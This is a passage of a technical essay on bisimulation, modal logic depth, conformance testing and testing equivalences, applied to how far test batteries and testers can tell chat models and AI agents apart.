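Li and Cotterell tested 12 sets of strings, five inside this class and seven outside. They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500, with 15 runs for each set. At least one transformer run reached 100% accuracy on each of the five sets inside the class, but none did on the other seven. On the even-or-odd task, the best run scored 52%, about the same as guessing. An LSTM, an older design that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a memory, reached 100% on all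 12 sets, so the training data were sufficient.

This agreement is striking, but rounding cannot fully explain it. The theoretical limit comes from attention weights rounding to zero, and the test strings were short enough for attention to cover every earlier position without this happening. Training failed to find solutions that the arithmetic would have allowed at these lengths. It also sometimes failed inside the class, where the average over all runs was only 89% on one of the five sets.

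These three results for transformers without positional encodings show that small changes to the assumptions lead to different logics. The first is an earlier theorem that Li and Cotterell build on.

| Attention | Rounding | Matching logic |
|---|---|---|
| Each position attends to a single other position | Everywhere | Temporal logic with "past", "future", "since" and "until" |
| Weighted average | Everywhere | Temporal logic with "past" only |
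| Weighted average | Everywhere except in the sums inside attention | Temporal logic that counts earlier positions |

Real language models use weighted averages, but they also have positional encodings. Yang and colleagues prove that deeper transformers remain strictly more powerful with three common kinds of encoding, although they need different sets of strings to show this. They left encodings out of their experiments because they expected the limits to appear only on extremely long inputs.

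The depth limits apply to a single pass through the network. GPT-3 had 96 layers, so for a model of that depth that met the assumptions of Yang and colleagues, the first set out of reach in the next-symbol task would be $L_{99}$. But a chat model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers runs through all its layers again for every symbol and can read what it has already written, so the number of layers no longer limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. In 2024, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed that such written reasoning lets transformers solve inherently sequential problems.

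## What a fixed number of rounds says about a test battery

The results on architectures compare every network of one design with every network of another, but an evaluator usually wants to compare two particular systems. Suppose a company replaces its chat model with a cheaper, compressed version, and both versions pass and fail the same items in a test battery. Four premises determine how much the company can conclude from this.

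### The argument in four premises

1. Each system is a fixed transition system, which stays the same from one item to the next.
2. Each item expresses a modal formula of depth at most $n$, over labels and atomic properties that both systems share.
3. The verdict on an item is the truth value of its formula at the system's starting state.
4. The battery separates any two systems that some formula of depth at most $n$ separates.

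Premises 1 to 3 are enough to show that $n$-round equivalent systems get identical results. If Duplicator can survive $n$ rounds from the starting states, the two states satisfy the same formulas of depth at most $n$, so they agree on every item.

The converse, that systems with identical results are $n$-round equivalent, needs premise 4 as well. If some formula of depth at most $n$ separated the two systems, by premise 4 some item would also separate them, and their results would differ. So if the results are identical, no such formula exists, and Duplicator can survive $n$ rounds, provided there are finitely many labels and atomic properties.

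A benchmark of single questions, each in a fresh conversation, has depth 1. Two chat models are 1-round equivalent if they can give the same replies to every opening prompt. No number of such questions can reveal that one of these models gives in when a user repeats a request it has just refused.

The company with the compressed model needs the converse, so it needs premise 4, which did not hold for the first battery given to agents P and Q. Spoiler wins the game on these agents in two rounds, but both passed the battery because neither of its depth-2 items was a distinguishing formula.

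The other premises can fail too. A provider may update a model between items, a tester may be unable to observe whether a formula is true, and a model that samples its output may pass an item on one run and fail it on another.

### What premise 4 costs

Premise 4 is demanding even in a tiny example. Two states have the same $n$-round type if they are $n$-round equivalent. If agents have only one kind of step and one atomic property $p$, "the agent has network access", there are two types at depth 0, with access and without.

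Like a characteristic formula, a type at depth $n+1$ combines a value of $p$ with a set of types from depth $n$, and here every combination is possible. If $c_n$ is the number of types at depth $n$, then

$$c_0 = 2, \qquad c_{n+1} = 2 \cdot 2^{c_n}.$$

So there are $2 \cdot 2^2 = 8$ types at depth 1, $2 \cdot 2^8 = 512$ at depth 2 and $2 \cdot 2^{512} = 2^{513}$ at depth 3, which has 155 digits.

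A battery with $m$ items has at most $2^m$ patterns of passes and fails, and premise 4 requires a different pattern for each type. The battery therefore needs at least $\log_2 c_n$ items, which is 1, 3, 9 and 513 for depths 0 to 3.

If any formula can be an item, these numbers are also enough, because a disjunction of characteristic formulas can pick out any set of types. We number the types in binary and choose the $i$th item to be true of exactly the types whose $i$th digit is 1. A system's results, written as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then give the number of its type.

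| Depth | Types | Items needed | Types in each item's disjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 512 | 9 | 256 |
| 3 | $2^{513}$ | 513 | $2^{512}$ |

Nobody could write down a disjunction of $2^{512}$ characteristic formulas. With an arbitrary numbering there is usually no way round this, but a careful numbering makes the disjunctions collapse into shorter formulas. At depth 1, the three items can be $p$, $\Diamond p$ and $\Diamond \neg p$. At depth 2, they can be $p$ and one item for each of the eight types at depth 1, such as

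$$\Diamond(p \wedge \Diamond p \wedge \neg\Diamond\neg p),$$

One such item is "the agent can reach a state with network access from which it can continue, but only to states with access". At depth 3, the tests can be $p$ and 512 items. Each item completely describes a possible next state for two further steps and mentions $p$ 25 times.

Even these shorter items are unlike those in a real benchmark. An evaluator asks whether an agent can delete a file without leaving a record, but has no reason to ask whether one of its next states fits a complete inventory. The trick also helps for only one more level. At depth 4, at least $2^{513} + 1$ items are needed, whatever formulas are chosen.

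Part of this growth comes from allowing several next states for one label. If every state has at most one next state, there are only 2, 6, 14 and 30 types at depths 0 to 3, and five items are enough for depth 3.

A chat model has far too many labels to benefit from this. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows $10^{30}$ opening prompts of ten words. Suppose every model gives one of only two possible replies to each prompt, and the reply to one prompt does not restrict the reply to another. A model could then behave in $2^{10^{30}}$ ways in the first exchange alone. A battery that satisfied premise 4 at depth 1 would need at least $10^{30}$ items.

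### One item for a known pair

Premise 4 requires so many tests because it covers every possible pair of systems. If a tester knows both systems completely, a single distinguishing formula is enough to tell them apart. Martens and Groote (2023) studied how hard it is to find a minimal one in *Computing minimal distinguishing Hennessy-Milner formulas is NP-hard, but variants are tractable*.

They proved that finding a formula with the fewest step operators is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known efficient method. Their proof starts from a logic puzzle in which the task is to choose truth values that meet a list of conditions such as "$x_1$ is true or $x_2$ is false". They turn this puzzle into two systems. In both, a run takes an opening step and then assigns a truth value to one variable per step.

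The first system has a branch that allows a last step labelled "false" after every choice. The second has a branch for each condition, which allows that step only if the choice violates the condition. So after a choice that meets every condition, only the first system can end in "false", while after any other choice both can. With $k$ variables, a distinguishing formula with $k + 2$ step operators exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

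Finding a formula of least depth takes polynomial time. Partition refinement gives the round in which each pair of states separates, so Spoiler can always choose a move that wins fastest. Among the formulas of least depth, Martens and Groote can also find one with the fewest nested negations. A formula of least depth can be exponentially long when written out in full, but it stays manageable if each repeated part is written only once.

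They tested this on a model of the link layer of IEEE 1394, the FireWire standard, with 188,568 states and 340,607 steps. They made five altered versions by removing one randomly chosen step from each, then looked for formulas that separate them from the original. The minimum depths needed for the five versions were 64, 37, 102, 76 and 18. An older method by Rance Cleaveland found much deeper formulas. For the first altered version, its formulas had an average depth of 247 over ten runs, and the deepest had depth 891.

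No battery of depth 17 could tell any of the five altered versions from the original, even though each version lacks a step that the original has. Computing the depth needed to tell them apart required the complete transition systems of both the original and the altered version, and nobody has a complete transition system for a large language model.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

An adaptive tester chooses each input after seeing the previous output, as a red-teamer does when talking to a chat model.

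*Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019) describes two kinds of test a tester can use to find out which state a known machine is in. A fixed distinguishing sequence is a single list of inputs that produces a different list of outputs from each state. In an adaptive distinguishing sequence, each input can depend on the outputs so far.

*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021) has an example with five possible states. The tester first sends the input $a$. Output 2 identifies the state. Output 0 leaves two candidates, which a second $a$ separates. Output 1 leaves the other two, which $b$ separates. One adaptive run of at most two inputs therefore identifies the state, while a tester with fixed sequences would need at least two runs.

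Adaptive testing saves effort, but it does not get round the limit on depth. "Send $a$; after output 0 send $a$ again and expect $u$; after output 1 send $b$ and expect $v$" is the formula

$$\langle a/0 \rangle \langle a/u \rangle \top \;\vee\; \langle a/1 \rangle \langle b/v \rangle \top,$$

which has depth 2 like any other test with two inputs. Choosing whole items adaptively makes no difference either. Two $n$-round equivalent systems get the same verdict on the first item, so the tester chooses the same second item for both, and so on to the end.

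The minimum numbers of items also stay the same. A series of $m$ pass-or-fail verdicts has at most $2^m$ possible outcomes, whether or not the tester adapts, so identifying a type at depth 3 still takes 513 items in the worst case.

Adaptive testing can save a great deal of work when a test is a sequence of inputs and the system may respond in several ways. Kushik and Yevtushenko (2015), in *Adaptive Homing is in P*, studied how to bring a machine from an unknown state into a known one. Their machines resemble a chat model in that one input can have several outputs, but the input and output together determine the next state. The shortest fixed list of inputs that brings such a machine into a known state can be exponentially long in the number of states. Deciding whether such a list exists is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP. If an adaptive solution exists, which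 chooses each input based on earlier outputs, an algorithm can construct it in polynomial time.

### Complete test suites

Engineers who test circuits and communication protocols often replace premise 4 with an assumption about the system. They start from a specification, usually a Mealy machine, a finite deterministic machine that produces one output for each input. A test is a sequence of inputs, and the implementation passes if it gives the same outputs as the specification.

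*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2025) explains that if the longest test has $N$ inputs, a faulty implementation can copy the specification for $N$ inputs and misbehave afterwards. The tester therefore has to assume that the implementation belongs to some class of machines, called a fault domain. A test suite is complete if it catches every faulty machine in that class. If the assumption holds, an implementation that passes a complete suite will match the specification on input sequences of any length, which is a stronger conclusion than $n$-round equivalence.

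The usual fault domain contains all machines with at most $k$ more states than the specification. For this domain, M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow independently developed the W-method in the 1970s. Each of its tests has three parts:

1. an input sequence that leads to some state of the specification;
2. any sequence of up to $k + 1$ further inputs;
3. a separating suffix, chosen from a set of input sequences that between them tell all the specification's states apart.

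The suffixes show which states are apart, meaning that some input sequence produces different outputs from them. If a suffix separates two states of the specification, any state of the implementation must be apart from at least one of them, because it cannot produce both outputs. With enough suffixes, each implementation state that the tests reach can match at most one state of the specification.

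*Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (Hierons and Mousavi, 2025) shows why $k + 1$ inputs are enough in the middle part. Suppose the specification has $s$ states. If the implementation passes the tests that have no middle part, the $s$ opening sequences lead to $s$ different states of the implementation. Suppose it still has a fault, and let $\ell$ be the length of the shortest middle part that exposes it. Each step before the last must lead to a state that the tests have not yet reached. Otherwise the tester could reach that state by a shorter route and expose the fault with a shorter middle part. The implementation therefore has at least $s + \ell - 1$ states. It has at most $s + k$, so $\ell$ is at most $k + 1$.

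For a specification with 10 states, 5 inputs and 3 possible extra states, the middle part can have up to four inputs. The number of choices is

$$1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781,$$

which makes $10 \times 781 = 7{,}810$ sequences before the separating suffixes. Nine suffixes are always enough for ten states, so the total is at most 70,290, and the tester can skip any test that is only the beginning of another.

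Without the W-method, the tester could use the general bound from partition refinement. The two machines have at most $10 + 13 = 23$ states in total, so 22 rounds are enough. But running every sequence of 22 inputs would take $5^{22}$ tests, more than two quadrillion.

The number of test sequences in the W-method rises quickly with the number of extra states. With four extra states, there are 39,060 sequences before the suffixes are added. With ten, there are 610,351,560. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states, so one forgotten variable could turn 10 states into 20, an increase of ten.

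### Larger fault domains, and a gap in the standard methods

The engineer F. C. Hennie raised this problem in 1964, and Vaandrager and Melse offer a solution. Their fault domain assumes that every state of the implementation lies within $k$ inputs of a state reached by one of the opening sequences, rather than setting a small limit on the number of states. It also includes all machines in which two opening sequences lead to equivalent states, because the suffixes would expose those machines anyway.

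The new domain is much larger for the same $k$. For a learned model of the FreeBSD 10.2 TCP server, with 55 states and 13 inputs, it contains machines with up to 9,309 states at $k = 2$. In the example with 10 states and 5 inputs, the formula gives up to 1,281 states at $k = 3$, compared with 13 in the old domain. Covering the larger domain requires no extra tests, because Vaandrager and Melse proved that the W-method and two of its refinements, the Wp and HSI methods, are already complete for it.

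Three other well-known methods, H, SPY and SPYH, save tests in ways that do not always preserve this. One counterexample uses a turnstile that unlocks when someone inserts a coin. SPYH produces five tests for it, which catch every faulty machine with up to three states. One faulty machine with five states passes all five tests, although each of its states lies within one input of the opening sequences. It gives a wrong output during the sequence coin, push, coin, push, which the suite contains only after an initial push.

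Whether real faults usually fall within the new domain is an open question. Vaandrager and Melse cite encouraging experiments by Felix Hübner and colleagues on a speed monitor and an airbag controller. In these experiments, test suites from the W and Wp methods found clearly more faults than random testing, even when the faulty system had more states than the methods allow for.

Hierons and Mousavi found that the W, Wp and HSI methods can also miss faults when the tester accepts outputs close to the specified ones. Their example is a thermostat with two inputs, "read" and "switch", and a tolerance of half a degree. Suppose "read" should return 19 degrees in one state and 20 in another. A reading of 19.5 is within tolerance for both, so it does not show which state the thermostat is in.

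The standard methods can produce a suite that misses a thermostat that fails to switch the heater back on at the third "switch" if the separating suffix is "read", but the suite catches this fault if the suffix is "switch". In general, Hierons and Mousavi proved that all three methods are complete again if they use only suffixes that strongly separate two states, meaning that no possible state can be accepted as both. A grader that accepts any answer close enough to a reference answer has the same problem, because one vague answer can be close to two incompatible references.

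Complete test suites are hard to apply to a language model because it has no small state machine as its specification and has a separate state for every transcript. They are more realistic for the ordinary software around the model, such as a harness or a permission system.

### Grading AI systems by depth

Some researchers have proposed measuring AI systems directly by how long a tester needs to tell them apart. *Identity from the Outside*, which defines equivalence within $k$ exchanges, calls its use of bisimulation theory an analogy for two reasons. First, bisimulation agrees with "no context can tell two systems apart" only under conditions that one has to check for each formal language. Second, both notions give a yes-or-no answer, while a personality clone behaves partly at random and resembles the person to some degree.

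For experiments, the paper therefore proposes a score. A judge talks to the clone or the original and says which one it was, and the score is

$$1 - |\,2 \cdot \text{accuracy} - 1\,|.$$

The clone scores 1 if a judge is right half the time and 0.5 if the judge is right three quarters of the time. The paper conjectures that the underlying model and a description of the person's character are enough to pass in short conversations, that memory matters in longer ones, and that over months judges notice whether experience changes the clone. The number of exchanges alone would not capture this, because ten exchanges over six months and ten thousand in a week test different things.

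The paper proposes to test the conjecture by weakening one component at a time, in trials lasting from ten minutes to six months. According to the paper, no known study has had judges try to detect a clone over weeks or months. The best existing evidence comes from questionnaires. Agents built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people reproduced their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. The comparison is fair because people's own answers vary, but survey answers are weak evidence of how well a clone would perform in a long conversation.

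*What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026) proposes a similar way to rank AI agents. Agent B talks either to another copy of B or to agent A, which tries to pass for B. If B correctly guesses which one it is talking to with probability at most $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$, then A counts as at least as intelligent as B. Mitropolsky suggests that the margin $\varepsilon$ might depend on the number of rounds.

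This proposal differs from premise 4 because the outcome depends on which questions B thinks to ask. Two agents could differ in the first exchange without B ever finding a prompt that shows it. Mitropolsky has not yet published experimental results, and has proved that the ranking is transitive only for a special class of agents in a modified version of the test.

*The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) studies testers that are programs with at most $m$ memory states, each interacting with a finite environment for $T$ steps. Two histories count as the same if no tester in the class can find a difference in what happens next. Nixon proves that merging such histories gives a unique smallest model of the environment. If the programs can also depend on the number of steps taken so far, this model preserves the expected score for any goal that depends only on what the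 tester sees and does.

The guarantee does not extend to goals that depend on hidden facts. In Tiger, a standard toy problem, an agent must open one of two doors without knowing which one hides a tiger, and the penalty depends on where the tiger is. Nixon proves a bound for such hidden rewards, but it is too weak to be informative in Tiger. Nixon's experiments use Tiger and other small artificial environments, not deployed AI systems.

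A game with $n$ rounds also counts a difference in round $n$ in full and ignores one in round $n + 1$. The measure that Abichandani and colleagues use for LLM agents has no cut-off. It compares two independent runs of the same agent from the same state and scores each pair of actions as 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. It then adds up the scores, weighting step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is less than 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a contradiction after 10 steps counts for about 0.35 and one after 50 steps for about 0.005.

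Abichandani and colleagues trained a network to estimate this sum from the current state and used the estimate as a reward for fine-tuning. The agents' performance varied less from run to run in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, and their final task progress improved in all eight. However, the measure is about consistency, so an agent that fails in the same way every time gets a perfect score.

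## What a tester can observe

Premise 3 treats the verdict on a test item as the truth value of a formula, but a formula can be true of a system even if no tester could find that out. Agents P and Q differ on the formula

$$\langle \text{open} \rangle \big( \langle \text{save} \rangle \top \wedge \langle \text{discard} \rangle \top \big),$$

which is true of P and false of Q. A tester who watches one run of P sees the agent either save or discard the file, and the run does not show that the other action was possible from the same state.

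One can also define equivalence by tests instead of formulas. De Nicola and Hennessy (1984), in *Testing Equivalences for Processes*, count two systems as equivalent if they pass the same tests, so the equivalence depends on the choice of tests. Van Glabbeek (1990), in *The Linear Time*, orders eleven equivalences from the literature by how finely they distinguish systems. Most correspond to an imaginary black box that contains the system and has some equipment on the outside for the tester.

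### Watching traces

The simplest box displays the label of the current step, and the tester writes down the labels as a trace. Two systems are trace equivalent if they can produce the same traces, as P and Q can.

On a slightly better box, the display goes blank when the system can do nothing more, so the tester also sees that a run has ended. The tester can then detect an agent that sometimes freezes after opening a file. It has the same traces as an agent that can always go on to save, but only the faulty agent can stop after "open". P and Q still look alike, because both stop only after "open, save" or "open, discard".

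### Noticing refusals

The tester can also have a switch for each action that allows or blocks it. If the system can do none of the allowed actions, the display goes blank and the tester records a refusal. A chat model that writes "I can't help with that" has not refused in this sense, because its reply is a visible step and part of the trace.

This is the first ability that lets the tester distinguish P from Q. The tester lets the agent open a file and then allows only "discard". P always discards the file, but Q stalls if it has reached the state "can only save". The corresponding formula is $\langle \text{open} \rangle \neg \langle \text{discard} \rangle \top$, which we also obtained from one of Spoiler's winning strategies.

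A single stall proves that the agent is not P, but a successful discard doesn't show which agent it is, because Q may have taken its other branch. De Nicola and Hennessy make this precise by treating tests as programs that communicate with the system and report success. A system *may* pass a test if some run succeeds, and *must* pass it if every run does. Both agents may pass "open, then discard", but only P must pass it. If there are no invisible steps and each state has finitely many next steps, two systems have the same may and must results on all such tests exactly when they can refuse the same actions after the same traces.

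The tester also has to know when the system has finished its previous step. One of the boxes in van Glabbeek's paper has a green light that stays on while the system is working. Without the light, the tester can learn only the traces, because an action that seems impossible may just be late. Likewise, if a test has a one-minute limit and the agent has not discarded a file by then, it may be unable to do so or may just be slow.

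A tester who observes only traces and refusals will miss some differences. Suppose we give Q one more "open" step, which leads to a state where it can both save and discard, as P can. Q could already produce every trace and refusal of this enlarged agent, so the tester cannot tell the two apart. A row of lamps showing which actions are possible at each pause would reveal the difference, because the save and discard lamps sometimes light together after "open" in the enlarged agent but never in Q.

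### Copying a state in mid-run

A tester who can copy the state does not need the lamps. After "open", the tester makes two copies, lets one save and the other discard, and sees whether both succeed. Both can succeed for P and for the enlarged agent, but never for Q. An undo button works as well as copying, since the tester can save the file, undo the save and then try to discard the file.

Copying can also show when a system made a choice. The three agents below log in before they open a file:

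```
U:   start --log in--> A --open--> can only save
                       A --open--> can only discard

V:   start --log in--> B --open--> can only save
     start --log in--> C --open--> can only discard

W:   everything in U, and also
     start --log in--> D --open--> can only save
```

After logging in, U behaves like Q, and opening the file determines whether the agent can save it or discard it. In V, logging in already determines this. Traces, refusals and lamps give the same results for both, because after logging in the agent can only open a file, and after that it can only save or only discard.

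A tester can tell U and V apart by copying each one after the login. One copy of U may end up able to save and the other able to discard, but two copies of V always end up with the same permission. If the tester copies V before the login, the two copies can log in differently and end up with different permissions, as copies of U can.

A tester who can both copy states and notice refusals can distinguish two systems unless they are ready similar. *Bisimulation Can't Be Traced* (Bloom, Istrail and Meyer, 2003; first version 1988) describes the formulas that match this ability. They may contain "and", "or" and $\langle a \rangle$, but "not" may only express that an action is currently impossible. In the corresponding game, Spoiler has to make every move in the same system, and Duplicator also loses if the two current states do not allow the same actions. *Process Equivalences as Global Bisimulations*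 (de Frutos Escrig and Gregorio Rodríguez) points out that the players have to play this game twice, once with Spoiler in each system.

### Examining every branch

U and W are ready similar, but they are not bisimilar. The formula

$$\langle \text{log in} \rangle [\text{open}] \langle \text{save} \rangle \top$$

means "the agent can log in so that, however it then opens a file, it can save it". It is true of W, because of state D, and false of U.

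Suppose a tester logs W in, makes a hundred copies, opens a file in each and finds that all of them can save. U could have produced the same record if all hundred copies happened to take the first branch. To establish the formula, the tester must know there is no other branch. Global testing is the ability to examine every next state that a label can lead to.

Milner imagined that the weather determines which of the possible next states a system goes to, that there are only finitely many kinds of weather, and that the tester controls the weather. The tester can then open the file in every kind of weather and see every branch.

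Abramsky (1987) proved in *Observation Equivalence as a Testing Equivalence* that a tester with all these abilities can distinguish two systems exactly when they are not observation equivalent. Observation equivalence is Milner's version of bisimilarity for systems that can also take silent steps, which no observer sees. If there are no silent steps and each state has finitely many next steps, it is the same as bisimilarity. The tests in Abramsky's theorem include operators that collect the results of all possible runs of a test and check whether every run succeeded, or whether at least one did. According to Ulidowski's *Equivalences on Observable Processes*, the theorem assumes that only finitely many labels can ever occur from a given state.

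### The objection to global testing

Bloom and colleagues object that nobody can carry out global tests. In their view, two programs should count as different only if someone could observe a difference "at the terminal". They support this with a theorem about larger programs built around the one under test, using any operations whose rules have a certain general form. These include operations that copy a running program and ones that act when another program cannot take a step. Two programs produce the same completed traces inside every such construction if and only if they are ready similar. So no harness of this kind can distinguish U from W.

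They also give the less artificial example of a communication link that accepts a value, waits one unit of time, and then either delivers the value or reports it lost. One design can lose the value only during the wait, while the other can also lose it on receipt. The designs are ready similar but not bisimilar, and it is hard to see why a user should care which one is installed.

Global testing also has the opposite problem of revealing too much. Van Glabbeek reports the argument that a tester who controlled the weather could find out which weather leads to which next state, and so could tell some bisimilar systems apart. Milner noticed another difficulty, which is that a fixed number of kinds of weather limits how many next states a label can lead to.

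Bloom and colleagues still consider bisimulation useful for proofs. If two programs are bisimilar, no tester of these kinds can tell them apart, and bisimilarity is often the easiest of these equivalences to prove. Bloom used it to verify a compiler for silicon chips because proving it was no harder than proving a weaker equivalence.

Ulidowski divides experiments into local and global ones. Attempting an action, noticing a refusal and copying are local. Copying counts as local because many operating systems can save a running program's state with a simple dump routine. Combining the results of all possible runs is global, and Ulidowski rejects it as impossible to implement.

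Ulidowski then argues that no other local experiment would add anything to copying and refusals, which makes copy-and-refusal equivalence the finest equivalence that one can test. The argument concerns how a tester may combine results from several copies. Write $\top$ for success and $\bot$ for failure, so that the set of possible results of a test is $\{\top\}$, $\{\bot\}$ or $\{\top, \bot\}$. With local experiments, the tester combines one result from each copy at a time, and the set of possible combined results is the union over all these cases. The global operator "every run succeeds" does not work like this:

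$$\forall\{\top, \bot\} = \{\bot\}, \qquad\text{but}\qquad \forall\{\top\} \cup \forall\{\bot\} = \{\top, \bot\}.$$

Ulidowski proves that adding any operator that works like this, and that never turns better results on the copies into a worse combined result, does not change what the tests can tell apart. The claim that these two conditions capture everything a real tester could do rests on an informal but plausible argument. For systems with no silent steps and finitely many next steps from each state, copy-and-refusal equivalence is the same as ready similarity, so Ulidowski reaches the same limit as Bloom and colleagues by a different route.

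The table shows six of the eleven equivalences in van Glabbeek's spectrum. Each row adds an ability to those above it and gives a pair of agents that the tester could not tell apart without the new ability.

| What the tester can do | Equivalence | Newly separated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the steps of a run | Trace | An agent that can save and one that cannot |
| See that a run has ended | Completed trace | An agent that may freeze after opening and one that never does |
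| Block actions and notice refusals | Failure | P and Q |
| See at each pause which actions are possible | Ready trace | Q and the enlarged Q |
| Copy a state in mid-run | Ready simulation | U and V |
| Examine every branch | Bisimulation | U and W |

Some equivalences in the full spectrum can't be ranked against each other, because each separates agents that the other doesn't. If the tester can copy an agent but can't notice refusals, the result is simulation equivalence, which separates U from V and P from Q but cannot detect the agent that sometimes freezes.

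If two systems are $n$-round equivalent, no tester in the table can separate them by experiments of at most $n$ steps, provided that attempting an impossible action and checking whether an action is possible both count as steps. The converse fails without global testing. Spoiler separates U from W in three rounds, but a tester who can only copy and notice refusals could not separate them in any number of steps.

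### Deterministic systems

In a deterministic system, the current state and the next label determine the next state. P is deterministic, but Q is not, because its starting state has two "open" steps.

David Park proved in 1981 that all these equivalences coincide for deterministic systems. To prove this, let $T(s)$ be the set of traces possible from state $s$, and suppose that labels carry all the relevant information, so there are no separate atomic properties. Let $R$ be the set of all pairs $(s, t)$ with $T(s) = T(t)$. It is enough to show that $R$ is a bisimulation.

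If $(s, t)$ is in $R$ and $s \xrightarrow{a} s'$, then the one-step trace $a$ is in $T(s)$ and therefore in $T(t)$, so there is a step $t \xrightarrow{a} t'$. Since $s'$ is the only state that $s$ can reach by an $a$-step, the traces of $s'$ are the traces of $s$ that begin with $a$, with that first $a$ removed. The same is true of $t'$ and $t$. Since $T(s) = T(t)$, we have $T(s') = T(t')$, so $(s', t')$ is in $R$. The same argument works for steps from $t$.

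So trace-equivalent deterministic systems are bisimilar. Every other equivalence in the spectrum lies between trace equivalence and bisimilarity, so they all coincide for deterministic systems. The same argument, limited to $n$ steps, shows that two deterministic states are $n$-round equivalent exactly when they have the same traces of up to $n$ steps.

### Chat interfaces and live agents

The application of these results to AI systems is reasoning from the theorems, with no experiments behind it.

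A chat model whose state is the visible transcript is deterministic in Park's sense, even if it samples its replies, because the prompt and the reply together determine the next transcript. Two such models with the same possible conversations are therefore bisimilar, and no other kind of experiment would reveal more than traces do about what a model can or cannot say. The theorem does not cover how often a model gives each reply.

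Copying can still save a great deal of work. Anthropic's standard interface is stateless, so a tester can send the same ten exchanges a hundred times, each time with a different eleventh prompt, instead of waiting for the same ten replies to come up again. The tester can also return to an earlier point in the conversation by sending a shorter transcript.

Two models that can produce the same conversations might still react differently to a transcript in which the tester has forged a reply that neither would give. To cover this case, we have to count inserting a particular reply as a step with its own label. The system remains deterministic but has many more traces to compare.

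Hidden reasoning reintroduces branching. Suppose a tester asks a chat model to think of either a cat or a dog and to reply only "ready". If the model picks one in its hidden reasoning, and that reasoning stays in the conversation, the model resembles Q because the same visible reply leads to one of two states. If the interface drops the reasoning, the model has to pick when the tester asks for the animal, so it resembles P, although the visible traces are the same in both cases.

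The tester can copy the conversation at "ready" many times and ask in each copy which animal it was. If one copy answers "cat" and another "dog", the choice was still open at "ready". If all copies answer "cat", the model may have chosen earlier, or it may be strongly biased toward answering "cat". Refusals do not help here, because the tester cannot forbid the reply "cat" and see whether the model gets stuck.

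The copies have to include the hidden reasoning, because the visible text alone would start the model from a state in which it has not yet chosen. With OpenAI's encrypted reasoning items, a tester can copy this reasoning without being able to read it. A tester can also continue from an earlier response by giving its identifier, as OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* describes. Two requests that continue from the same response would work as two copies.

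Private memory has the same effect as hidden reasoning if the model consults notes from earlier conversations and the tester cannot see those notes. Tools that change, such as the file server behind Q, also have this effect. Better logs can remove this kind of branching. If the file server recorded the permission in its "file opened" message, Q's two "open" steps would have different labels, and traces alone would separate Q from P.

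An agent that acts on live services allows different experiments. The tester can watch its tool calls and can often notice refusals, because an impossible call returns an error. If the tester can also list the tools available at each point, the list works much like the row of lamps, although a listed tool may still fail when the agent calls it.

But the tester usually cannot copy the whole state. Restarting the agent does not unsend an email or restore a deleted file. The tests require copies that do not affect each other, so the tester cannot run two copies of the agent against the same service, where one may delete a file before the other looks for it.

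Such a tester can tell P from Q but not U from V. For example, an auditor could find out that an agent sometimes leaks a file after opening it, but not whether the agent was already bound to leak it when it logged in. A tester of a chat model with hidden reasoning is in nearly the opposite position, because they can copy states but can't observe that a reply is impossible.

A tester can also copy an agent if the test environment can save and restore its full state, as a virtual machine can. The copy includes only what is inside the environment, so the tester has to replace outside services, such as a bank or a mail provider, with simulations. The results then apply to the agent together with the simulated services, and the real services may branch where the simulations do not.

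Even a developer with full control of a model could hardly carry out global testing, because the model can produce too many hidden reasoning texts. The developer could come close to controlling the model's random choices by fixing the random numbers used for sampling, and limiting the length of the texts would make their number finite. But a vocabulary of 1,000 words already allows $10^{300}$ texts of 100 words.

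## Systems that behave at random

Suppose two chat models screen payments and behave alike except on one invoice. One model approves it 50% of the time and the other 90% of the time, and each rejects it the rest of the time. Since both models can approve or reject the invoice, Duplicator can copy every step Spoiler makes, so the two models are bisimilar.

A tester can still tell them apart by showing each model the invoice 20 times, in fresh conversations, and identifying a model as the 90/10 one if it approves at least 15 times. The 50/50 model reaches 15 approvals about 2% of the time, and the 90/10 model falls short about 1% of the time. This test depends on how often a model approves the invoice, which no plain modal formula can express. Premise 3 therefore fails for repeated runs, and even bisimilar systems can get different results.

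Plain bisimulation is far too coarse for language models in one respect and too fine in another. Two models with the same vocabulary and length limit are bisimilar if they give every possible reply some positive probability, however differently their developers trained them. But if a developer makes one of these models skip every word with a probability below one in a trillion, that model can no longer give some replies, so Spoiler wins, although hardly any user would notice.

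Abichandani and colleagues point out that an agent can behave differently from run to run even with random sampling turned off, because of rounding errors, differences in hardware and varying tool outputs.

### Probabilistic bisimilarity

Larsen and Skou's *Bisimulation through probabilistic testing* (1991) adapted bisimulation to probabilistic systems. Let $P_a(s, C)$ be the probability that attempting a step labelled $a$ from state $s$ succeeds and leads to a state in the set $C$. For a chat model, attempting the label $(p, r)$ means sending the prompt $p$, and the attempt succeeds if the reply is $r$.

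A probabilistic bisimulation is a way of sorting states into classes such that any two states $s$ and $t$ in the same class have the same atomic properties and satisfy

$$P_a(s, C) = P_a(t, C) \quad \text{for every label } a \text{ and every class } C.$$

Two states are probabilistically bisimilar if some probabilistic bisimulation puts them in the same class. The 50/50 and 90/10 models are not bisimilar, because "approve" has probability 0.5 in one and 0.9 in the other.

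Only the total probability of reaching each class matters. Suppose agent M tosses a coin to pick one of its two mirrored servers. Its two open states are in the same class, which it reaches with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$, so M is still equivalent to agent P.

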